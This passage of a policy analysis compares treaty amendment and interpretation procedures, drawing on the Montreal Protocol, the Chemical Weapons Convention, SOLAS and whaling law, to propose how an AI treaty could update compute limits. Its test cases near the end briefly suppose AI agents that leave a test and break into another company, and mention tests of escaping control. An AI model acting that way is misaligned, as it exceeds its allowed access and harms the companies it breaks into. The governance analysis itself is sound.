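1. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and the parties assess their controls in the light of it.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
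3. The parties try to agree by consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice, including those that voted against it.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol do not need ratification. The parties adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and most of it became binding on all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' notice before adoption, the process took about 14 months. The parties have used this procedure many times. In 1990 they replaced the original 50 percent cut in the main chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996 for richer countries.

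Previously, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by the Ozone Secretariat replaced that condition with the two separate majorities. An AI treaty that copied the old rule might weight votes by computing power, which would give a veto to any state with more than half the world's AI chips. A treaty that copied the newer rule could divide states into those with frontier laboratories and those without. But if only the United States and China had such laboratories, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto.

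Adjustments can change limits only for chemicals the protocol already controls. To add hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, the parties had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The amendment, as published in the Canada Treaty Series, also lets the parties adjust the figures for each chemical's warming effect. An AI treaty on this model could lower a FLOP limit quickly, but would need a full amendment to cover a new kind of AI that took little computation to train.

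### The Novichok amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure covers administrative or technical changes to the annexes, and all changes to the schedules. We have full dates for only one completed use of the procedure to change the schedules, which followed a poisoning in England.

On 4 March 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury in June killed Dawn Sturgess. Britain thought Russia was highly likely to be involved, and Russia rejected the accusation.

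The Novichok agent was not in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The schedules had not changed since April 1997, despite published allegations that Soviet scientists worked on such agents (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). Using it as a weapon was already illegal, but states had no duty to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

In April 2018, laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity. The OPCW's scientific advisers then recommended that the parties consider changing the schedules, and in October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. The dates below come from the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) and a note by the OPCW (2020).

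| Step | Time limit in Article XV | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal reaches the Director-General | Day 0 | 16 October 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | Day 60 | 14 December 2018, day 59 |
| Executive Council's recommendation | Day 90 | 14 January 2019, day 90 |
| End of the period for objections | 90 days after states receive the recommendation | One state objected |
| Decision by the full Conference, if anyone objects | Its next session | 27 November 2019, day 407 |
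| Notice to all parties | None | 10 December 2019, day 420 |
| Change takes effect | 180 days after the notice | 7 June 2020, day 600 |

The full route under Article XV takes about 360 days if nobody objects. Its four periods (60, 90, 90 and 180 days) add up to 420 days, but the first two both start when the proposal arrives. The single objection added some 240 days. The objection could not stop the change, because the Conference could still adopt it, and the result bound every party.

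Russia had submitted its own list in November 2018, and the list also met an objection. After talks with the three Western sponsors, Russia submitted a revised version, and the Conference adopted both proposals on the same day. Letting each side add its own chemicals probably made agreement easier. Kelle describes the result as an island of cooperation while the parties were otherwise deadlocked over compliance.

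The Western proposal described whole families of molecules, with carbon chains of up to ten atoms in several positions, so a chemist can't escape the schedule by slightly lengthening a chain. An AI annex could likewise describe a class of models instead of naming products that their developers will soon replace.

The longest delay came before the procedure started. Over 21 years passed between the schedules taking effect and the first proposal to add Novichoks, and the time limits in Article XV apply only once a government proposes a change. Kelle recommends that the parties reaffirm the general-purpose criterion, because no list can include everything the ban covers.

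National law can also lag behind an annex change. Australia amended its regulations in time for the one that took effect on 7 June 2020, according to DFAT's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. Canada co-sponsored that change, but its treaty series lists it as in force for Canada only from 5 February 2021, eight months later.

### Silence as consent at sea

Changes to international shipping rules used to need governments' active approval. None of the amendments to the 1960 safety convention, SOLAS, that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect, according to *Conventions*, the International Maritime Organization's explanation of how its treaties work.

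The 1974 version of SOLAS reversed the default for amendments through a procedure called tacit acceptance. An adopted amendment to most of the technical annexes counts as accepted after two years unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The organisation's safety committee can shorten the two years to one. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

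Tacit acceptance works because most governments don't respond to most proposed amendments. A ministry too busy to reply counted against the amendment under the old rule, but now counts in favour. SOLAS also lets a government opt out of an annex amendment by objecting, while the amendment takes effect for everyone else.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it would take a skilled person, doubles about every four months. The table applies that rate and the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability to the older procedures.

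| Procedure | Duration | Growth in task length | How much looser a fixed FLOP limit becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules, no objection | 360 days | 8 times | 3 times |
| Montreal adjustments of 1995, with notice | 14 months | 11 times | 3.6 times |
| Tacit acceptance in shipping | 18 to 24 months | 23 to 64 times | 5 to 9 times |
| Novichok, from proposal to effect | 600 days | 30 times | 6 times |

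Neither trend is certain to continue, and a model that can work eight times longer isn't necessarily eight times more dangerous. But even the fastest of these procedures takes almost a year. For a FLOP limit to keep up with a trend that triples every year, the parties would have to start each change as soon as the previous one took effect, without anyone ever objecting.

The parties could choose the number they expect to need when a change to the annex takes effect. This helps when AI progress is steady but not when there is a sudden advance.

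### The powers in the AI drafts

Both versions of the MIRI text allow much faster changes. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size at which states must declare a cluster, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The versions differ on who sits on that council.

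In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and each can veto any change. An emergency limit could therefore bind either of them against its will for no more than 30 days. The two can also amend the main text by mutual agreement. Other parties may suggest amendments, but these take effect without their votes or ratifications. States accepted nothing close to this in any of the older treaties.

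The If Anyone Builds It draft has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. If members can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could set a limit for the whole world, and neither the United States nor China would have a veto. Amendments to the main text need every party's acceptance. A state that disliked a new limit could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters to do so.

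In its notes, MIRI acknowledges that world leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power. As an alternative, it suggests giving each definition its own procedure, depending on how much the definition matters and how fast the underlying technology changes. For example, changing the definition of an AI chip might require a slow vote, while a FLOP limit could change overnight.

The emergency power's speed is useful because a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so a tighter limit that took effect after 90 days would come too late to stop it. However, the articles that grant the power don't stop a Director-General from reissuing a lapsed change on day 31, and doing so repeatedly would bypass the council.

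The European Union's AI Act is an example of delegated power. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 training-compute threshold when technical developments, such as more efficient algorithms, make that necessary. National parliaments don't vote on the change, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, each have three months to block it and can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless either body opposes the renewal. Either body can also revoke the power at any time.

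The Commission can change the threshold without a new ratification because the member states had already given the Union lawmaking powers. It must keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, so it might well raise the number as ordinary models grow, whereas MIRI would expect to lower it.

### A court that refused to follow later decisions

Even if a treaty says that later changes bind everyone, a national court might not apply them. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US federal appeals court heard a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Richer countries had to stop producing it by 2005, except for critical uses approved by the parties to the Montreal Protocol. The parties approved an amount for the United States and added conditions, including that users should draw on existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the Environmental Protection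 Agency's rules broke those conditions.

The court treated the parties' later decisions as political commitments between governments and held that American courts could not enforce them as law. It reasoned that if the decisions were law, an international body would be making rules for Americans that neither Congress nor the president had approved, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

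The ruling is an obstacle for an AI treaty, but it concerned decisions about exemptions, not the adjustments under Article 2(9), which the protocol expressly makes binding. In the Clean Air Act, Congress had also defined the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments, and required the agency to speed up its own phase-outs if the protocol's timetable becomes faster.

Drafters can't rely on Congress doing the same for AI, but the treaty could require each party to pass a law that lets its regulator adopt new annex limits. An American company would then have to obey a rule made by an American agency under an American statute. Opponents could still argue that Congress had delegated too much power, and a later Congress could repeal the law. The United States would remain bound internationally, but its courts might not stop a company from starting a training run that exceeded the new limits.

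### Formulas, expiry dates and emergencies

A formula in the ratified text avoids much of the constitutional objection, because parliaments approve every future number in advance. For a limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold each year, the formula would be

limit after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

After four years the limit would be about 1.2 × 10^22, just above the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. The difficulty is the formula's assumption that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency only doubled each year, a limit of 6.3 × 10^22 would offset four years of gains, and the formula's limit would be five times too low. If efficiency improved fivefold each year, the limit would need to be 1.6 × 10^21, and the formula's limit would be almost eight times too high.

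Drafters could tie the formula to a measurement instead. Each year the technical body would work out the least compute needed to match a reference model, and the limit would fall by the same proportion. The limit would then follow real progress, but the body would need to know about the best methods, which companies keep secret. Governments would also argue about the measurement instead of the limit.

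An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces the parties to look at a number again. But if a ban simply lapses after three years, any government that dislikes it only has to block the renewal. A safer clause would change what happens on expiry:

> The limit in Annex 1 falls to one-third of its previous level at the end of every third year unless the parties have renewed or replaced it by then.

Governments whose companies wanted a higher limit would then have to negotiate. Those that wanted a lower limit would have a reason to stall, but stalling would get them only a threefold cut, after three years in which the trend had probably loosened the limit 27-fold.

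An emergency power with later review is hard to replace when advances are sudden. Drafters could close the gap in MIRI's version by barring the Director-General from repeating a lapsed change without new evidence and requiring that the council receive the evidence on the first day. The council would still have to judge technical claims within a month, possibly about a model that only one government had seen.

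### Safeguards that states might ask for

Opt-outs make it easier for states to join a treaty, but also easier for them to weaken it. Under the whaling convention of 1946, a state that objects within 90 days to a change in the catch rules isn't bound by it. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales lawfully under the convention. An opt-out by the United States or China would defeat the purpose of an AI treaty. One by a country with no large data centres would do little harm at first, though companies might move there.

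Requiring a supermajority to update the annex protects states against small coalitions, but it protects the biggest AI powers only if the treaty also counts their votes separately, as the Montreal Protocol does for developing countries.

Drafters could also limit the direction of quick changes. If the fast procedure could only tighten a limit, companies couldn't lobby to loosen it in a hurry. But a mistaken cut would then be hard to reverse, and governments would be wary of signing a rule that could only become stricter. A cap on the size of each change would reassure them:

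> The technical body may lower the training limit by no more than a factor of three in any twelve months, and never below 10^22 FLOP. A change takes effect after 30 days unless a third of the parties, or any two states with declared clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents, object.

Cutting the limit by a factor of three each year would match the usual trend, but a jump like the transformer's 7.2-fold saving would take two yearly cuts to offset. The floor of 10^22 would keep small laboratories out of the ban. With threefold yearly cuts, however, the limit would reach that floor after about 4.2 years, and any further cut would need a full amendment.

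Under the two-state objection rule, the United States and China could block a cut only by acting together. That might be the most blocking power either would accept the other having. Whether they would accept the rule at all depends largely on how much they trust the technical body that proposes the number.

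## Who decides what the definition covers

The parties need to trust the technical body's reading of the definition's words as well as its numbers. The definition by Scher and colleagues, for example, leaves it unclear whether a search through ten trial models counts as ten lawful training runs or one illegal run. The developer's government will probably say ten, and a rival government one. Every kind of definition leaves doubtful cases like this, so a treaty's definition is incomplete unless the treaty says who settles them.

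### Rules for reading a treaty

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention starts from a term's ordinary meaning and also requires readers to consider any later agreement between the parties about that meaning, and any later practice that establishes their agreement. If every party to an AI treaty agreed in a two-page note that a search counts as one run, the note would carry great weight even without an amendment. Article 32 lets readers consult the negotiators' records to confirm a meaning, or to determine one if the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

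Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each official language version of a treaty has equal authority unless the treaty says otherwise. Where two versions differ, readers should choose the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. UN treaties normally have six official languages. In French, *contrôle* often means checking rather than command, so "human control" might be a weaker requirement in the French version than in the English one.

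General rules can also be read to cover technology that their drafters didn't know about, which Just Security describes as "evolutionary interpretation". The International Court of Justice (ICJ) took this approach when it said the rules on the use of force apply to any weapon.

None of these articles appoints the person who does the reading. Unless a treaty names someone, each state interprets it for itself.

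| Who decides | Example | Time taken | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | None | Each can rule in its own favour |
| Meeting of all the parties | Chemical Weapons Convention | 19 years in the case below | The losing side may reject the result |
| Executive council | Both MIRI drafts | Days, if members agree | Members may vote for their allies or veto |
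| Technical secretariat | Research Controls division in the MIRI text | Days or weeks | Governments may not accept officials' rulings on security |
| Arbitrators | South China Sea case, 2013 to 2016 | Three and a half years | China refused to take part and rejected the award |
| International Court of Justice | Whaling in the Antarctic | Almost four years | Both states must have accepted its jurisdiction |

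### The missile treaty that changed its meaning

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article V barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article II defined these defences as systems to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

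In 1983 President Reagan announced research into a missile shield that might use lasers in space. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty defined a missile defense system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On the usual reading, the treaty still covered lasers, because the word "currently" showed that the list only described the technology of 1972.

On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems. The argument rested on a statement, agreed alongside the treaty, that the two governments would discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles". Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, reasoned that this statement would have been pointless if Article V already banned those systems, so the treaty must restrict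 only their deployment. Defenders of the usual reading replied that the statement was needed for fixed systems on land, which Article V doesn't mention.

The Soviet Union, American allies and many members of Congress objected. Eight days later the secretary of state, George Shultz, said that the new reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the old one for the time being. Senator Sam Nunn studied the secret negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that it didn't support the new reading. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the old reading, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to it.

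No judge was involved, and the treaty's joint commission could only discuss disagreements. Congress provided the check. An AI treaty couldn't rely on legislatures to do this in every country, least of all in China, where the legislature doesn't challenge the leadership on security.

The episode also has a lesson for drafting. A definition of AI training will describe the methods of its day, and negotiators will be tempted to add that they will discuss any new method later. A government that invents one could then argue, as Sofaer did, that a promise to discuss it implies permission in the meantime. One more sentence would close that gap:

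> A method unknown when this treaty was signed falls under its limits until the parties agree otherwise.

### Whaling "for purposes of scientific research"

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". In 1986 Japan withdrew its objection to the ban on commercial whaling, and it began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. Over 18 years its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales. A second programme, JARPA II, started in 2005 with yearly targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

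Australia sued on 31 May 2010. According to *Declaration of Judge Keith*, the governments had spent three years trying to negotiate a settlement, and the talks failed days after Australia filed its case.

The summary of the ICJ's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) shows how a court can examine a claimed purpose. The judges held that whether a state's programme is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". They asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for achieving Japan's stated aims, and set aside the private motives of Japanese officials. They declined to define scientific research, and rejected a four-part definition that Australia had taken largely from one of its experts.

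The record did not fit those aims well:

- Japan doubled the minke target and added two species, although the second programme's aims overlapped considerably with the first's.
- It killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, without changing its targets or its aims.
- It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks.
- It could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of them on the programme's stated aims, after killing about 3,600 minke whales.
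- The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on other methods.

By twelve votes to four, the judges found that the permits were not for purposes of research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

The method would transfer well to an exemption for AI safety research. Suppose a government permits a laboratory to train twelve models above the treaty's limit in order to study deception. Three years later the laboratory has trained two, published nothing about deception and put one on sale. A court could rule against the government without defining safety research or finding that anyone lied. This part of a purpose test works best because it relies on conduct instead of intention.

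The judgment came 46 months after Australia filed its case against Japanese whaling. That would be too slow for an AI treaty. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a fixed FLOP limit would become about 67 times too loose in that time. Japan also kept whaling while the case was pending, and killed 273 minke whales in just two of those seasons.

Winning also had limited effects. Payne (2014) notes in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling didn't affect Japan's hunt in the northern Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the convention's terms. The Fisheries Agency of Japan stresses in *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in the case* that the Court did not reject lethal methods as such. Japan designed a new Antarctic programme, and a review concluded that the proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", according to Legal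 Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015).

Australia couldn't take the new programme to the same court because, on 6 October 2015, Japan excluded disputes about "living resources of the sea" from the Court's jurisdiction (quoted in ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited*, 2015). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives as the reason the UN law of the sea convention, which has its own procedures for disputes. In 2019 Japan left the whaling convention.

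The United States gave notice in October 1985 that it would stop accepting the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and China doesn't accept it either. An AI treaty would therefore need its own clause sending disputes to the Court, and both governments would have to agree to it.

The Court can also give an advisory opinion on a general question, such as what "loss of control" means in a treaty, without a lawsuit. The UN General Assembly can request one, and it can authorise some UN bodies to do so. Governments may find this easier to accept than a lawsuit, but it isn't much quicker. The Assembly asked about climate change in 2023, and the judges answered unanimously in July 2025 (Hong, 2025, *From Ethics to Law*). The law professor Sourgens notes that the opinion clarified the law but didn't find any particular state in breach.

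### Gas in a theatre

In October 2002 armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of a drug related to the anaesthetic fentanyl, then stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Governments agreed that this covered tear gas, whose effects pass quickly, but disagreed about drugs that act on the brain and can kill at slightly above the intended dose. Some read "law enforcement" as a broad permission, with riot control as just one example. Others feared that police stocks of such drugs would bring back the weapons the convention had abolished.

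The argument lasted 19 years. On 1 December 2021 the parties decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement under the convention. Russia voted against.

The vote easily met the two-thirds majority the convention requires, since abstentions don't count. But the 85 states in favour are only 44% of the 193 parties, and the Vienna Convention refers to later agreement "between the parties". In the whaling case, the judges refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreed interpretation. Russia could argue that the 2021 decision isn't one either.

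After the vote, the 85 governments that supported the decision would find it very hard to claim the exemption for their own police, and a chemist asked to prepare such an aerosol can point to the decision. The vote didn't change the mind of the government whose conduct had started the argument. An AI treaty could state in advance that interpretations adopted by two-thirds of its members bind all of them, but the largest AI powers would probably want a veto in return.

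### What the MIRI drafts leave to their authorities

Scher and colleagues leave most everyday interpretation to officials. Their Research Controls division would "interpret and clarify" which research the agreement restricts and answer questions from scientists. A researcher who found a way to run large models on a phone, for example, would have to ask whether the method might also make training much cheaper. An emergency change to the rules lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, but the draft sets no expiry for a clarification. Either the United States or China could veto a clarification, but no other government could.

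The same veto weakens the council's ability to judge violations. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and then go to the council. The council can order more monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions. But it acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each presumably block a finding against itself. Each could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection that one state demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it.

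The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty gives neither the United States nor China a veto. Six votes on its council might be enough to find that the United States had broken the treaty, and the Senate would be unlikely to accept that rule.

The If Anyone Builds It draft also lets individual states decide when to act against a suspected breach. A party with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on AI hardware. It should try measures such as sanctions first, unless time is short, and the council reviews the action afterwards. A government could therefore bomb a data centre before anyone else had ruled on whether the definition covered the work inside. MIRI set short deadlines for explanations in the hope that states would wait for a ruling. The American reinterpretation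 of the missile treaty in 1985 shows how far a government may stretch a definition in its own favour, and this draft could allow a government to use force on the basis of such a reading.

### Exemptions for national security

Neither MIRI draft exempts military models from the limits on training. Both would adapt the inspections to each site's sensitivity, and MIRI admits that other parties might see this as unfair. Actual negotiators would probably face demands for larger concessions to militaries. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

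Who controls an exemption depends on its wording. World trade law lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, held that judges can check whether such an emergency exists, although the state has wide freedom in how it responds. The United States maintains that no panel may review such a claim.

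Suppose a defence ministry trains a model for analysing intelligence with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the MIRI limit.

| Wording of the exemption | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever a party "considers necessary" for its security | Mostly the ministry's own government | Lawful unless the claim is plainly in bad faith |
| Whatever "is necessary" for its security | A court or panel | Lawful only if the government can justify it, perhaps with secret evidence |
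| Lighter inspection, same limit | The treaty's inspectors | Illegal, but harder to detect |
| A fixed allowance of uninspected chips | Nobody, inside the allowance | Depends on the size of the allowance |

The last wording has a nuclear precedent. Under the usual agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that isn't banned, such as a submarine's reactor. It must tell the agency how much it has withdrawn, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

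An allowance of uninspected chips works only if the training limit is high. A ministry running 5,000 H100s at full speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, but it would need more than six years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27.

A withdrawal clause also acts as a security exemption. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets a state leave if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state alone makes that judgement, though it would lose its large chip clusters by leaving.

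### Who may see a secret model

Whoever settles a dispute needs evidence, and the best evidence is often a model its owner wants to keep secret. The two MIRI drafts handle this problem in opposite ways.

In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. That would help the two powers trust each other. But if a French company submitted its training code for approval, anything the technical body kept on file would go to the governments of the company's strongest competitors.

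The If Anyone Builds It draft keeps declared runs confidential unless the agency finds a violation. The agency's officials test models at its own or monitored sites, and other governments see a model only if its owner agrees. This protects companies and military secrets better. But council members might have to rely on the agency's summary alone when voting on whether a model had crossed a line, and a government that lost the vote could say that the members who voted had never seen the evidence.

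Both drafts strike a similar bargain on surprise inspections. They require access within 24 hours, but they limit inspections to 20 a year in each country and let both the inspected state and the requesting state approve the team. An inspected state could therefore reject the expert most likely to understand what was on the screens, although the treaty body would keep a list of approved inspectors to limit such disputes.

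### While the decision is pending

If it takes a month to decide whether the definition covers a training run, the decision may come too late for a run that finishes in twelve days. The treaty therefore needs a rule for what happens while a decision is pending, and in practice that rule may matter more than the final decision.

Under the MIRI drafts, developers mostly have to wait for a decision before they can start or resume a large training run. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a run large enough to need monitoring can't begin without the inspectors' written approval. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend its review any number of times, subject to an appeal. Both drafts also let the technical body pause a run that shows worrying behaviour until it considers the run safe.

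Courts can also issue interim orders, sometimes quickly. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, 18 days after Ukraine filed its case. The order was binding, but Russia ignored it. Australia never asked for such an order in its whaling case.

Stopping a run is expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. If they last four years, each idle month wastes about $65 million, not counting staff or the lead a competitor gains. Governments could also abuse the rule. If every complaint froze a run for the five days allowed for an explanation, a rival government that complained 20 times a year could keep a laboratory idle for 100 days.

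The sensible default depends on what the parties could undo. A developer can save a half-trained model and resume later, so a short pause does little lasting damage, whereas nobody can recall a model's parameters after publication. Both should stop during a dispute. A service that hospitals already use is different, since switching it off might itself hurt people, and it should usually continue under closer watch. A clause along these lines might read:

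> If a party challenges a training run or the publication of a model, the activity stops for up to 14 days. The pause continues after that only if the council reviews the evidence and votes to extend it. A party whose challenges fail three times in a year may not obtain another pause that year.

The developer's government could still spend the 14 days arguing that the activity isn't a "training run". The clause would need to let the technical body decide that question provisionally on the first day.

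## Combining the definitions and testing them on the same cases

A treaty can combine several definitions, using a numerical threshold to settle most cases quickly and other clauses to deal with the systems the threshold misclassifies. A dispute over whether something is a "training run" then matters less, because the treaty may have another way to cover it. The EU's AI Act works like this, and MIRI's draft does in part.

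### The European presumption

The AI Act uses a definition in words, a number and an official decision to identify the riskiest general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a model poses a systemic risk if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also classify any other general-purpose model as a systemic risk by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

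Because of the presumption, the Commission doesn't have to test a model above the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can include arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the regulated class.

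According to the European Commission, a company may argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and got a mediocre model would have a reasonable case. A developer whose model is as capable as the best but refuses dangerous requests would have a weaker case, because refusing doesn't remove the dangerous capabilities.

The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the Act's recitals, companies should know in advance that they will cross the threshold, since large training runs take a lot of planning. A company that gives notice that early must submit its arguments before it has a finished model to test. Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the company's duties end when the company is told. If the Commission rejects them, the duties have applied since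 the model crossed the threshold, so a company that doesn't prepare while it waits is taking a risk.

Below the threshold, the Commission has to justify designating a model. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had already held its first meeting when The Brussels Times published *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, they include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. A question-and-answer page by the European Commission adds test results, the number of users and the tools a model can reach. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment", so no single criterion is decisive.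 After a designation, the company has to argue for any change, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### The presumption in the MIRI draft

Because inspectors can't test for superintelligence, Scher and colleagues propose that AI development which breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* contains the same rule.

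If a company trains a model on tax law with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit, without asking anyone, the draft treats this as an attempt to build superintelligence. It provides no procedure for showing that the company only wanted to sell tax advice. The company's government could still dispute the count of operations, but otherwise the company has to make its case before training, by asking the technical body for an exception.

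| | EU AI Act | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What crossing the number establishes | The model has high-impact capabilities | The developer was aiming at superintelligence |
| How a developer can escape the presumption | By arguing that its model poses no systemic risk | By getting authorisation before training |
| Who must act on smaller systems | The Commission, by designating them | The technical body, by lowering the limits or pausing a monitored run |
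| Consequence of losing the argument | Duties to assess and reduce risks and report incidents | Breach of the treaty's main prohibition |

Both texts put the burden on developers above the threshold, but a mistake has much worse consequences under MIRI's. A harmless model that falls into the European class gets extra tests and paperwork. Under MIRI's rule, a harmless training run could lead to sanctions. But a presumption that nobody can rebut is easier to enforce between rival states, because they only have to agree on the count. The European version depends on an institution that can judge a company's arguments and on courts that can correct it.

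### An illustrative combined draft

Article I of *If Anyone Builds It* bans superintelligence "by any means" and activities that "materially advance" toward it, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. A combined draft can likewise start with a broad prohibition and make it usable in later clauses. The draft below is only an illustration.

> (1) No party shall develop, hold or use a dangerous AI system, or allow anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. A dangerous AI system is one that could help people cause mass death, or that could act outside human control. (2) The parties shall presume that a system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, unless its developer shows otherwise in tests run by the technical body. (3) The council may, by a two-thirds vote, designate any other system as dangerous if it does as well in any one of those tests as a system covered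 by clause 2. (4) Clause 1 does not apply to a system whose type and scale fit a peaceful or protective purpose that its holder has declared, as long as the holder can see what the system is doing and can stop every copy within one hour. (5) The parties shall review the number in clause 2 every two years. If they do not agree on a new number, the existing number falls to one-ninth of its value.

Clause 4 makes the ban work more like a licence. A company could keep running a chatbot on its own servers if it could monitor and stop the model, but it couldn't publish the model's parameters. The reduction to one-ninth in clause 5 offsets two years in which the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year.

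### Six cases

The table tests this draft against a simple version of each single method:

- The compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP.
- The capability threshold is a set level in tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and escaping control.
- The harm trigger uses the Californian figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and applies when the harm is foreseeable.
- The list forbids using AI to make mass-casualty weapons, to launch nuclear weapons or to break into computers without authorisation.
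- The purpose test is the rewritten version of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Article II.

| Case | Compute | Capability | Harm | List | Purpose | Combined draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large model that passes every safety test | Covered | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered | Covered until its developer rebuts the presumption |
| Small biology model trained on dangerous data | Not covered | Covered | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed | Disputed |
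| Distilled copy of a frontier model, published by a rival | Not covered | Covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered | Covered once designated |
| Agents that leave a test and break into another company | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Covered |
| Secret military model | Covered | Disputed | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed | Covered |
| Routine scientific simulation on AI chips | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

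Compute and capability each clearly cover two cases, and the other three methods do not clearly cover any. Whether the harm trigger applies is disputed in four cases because someone has to forecast what each model could lead to.

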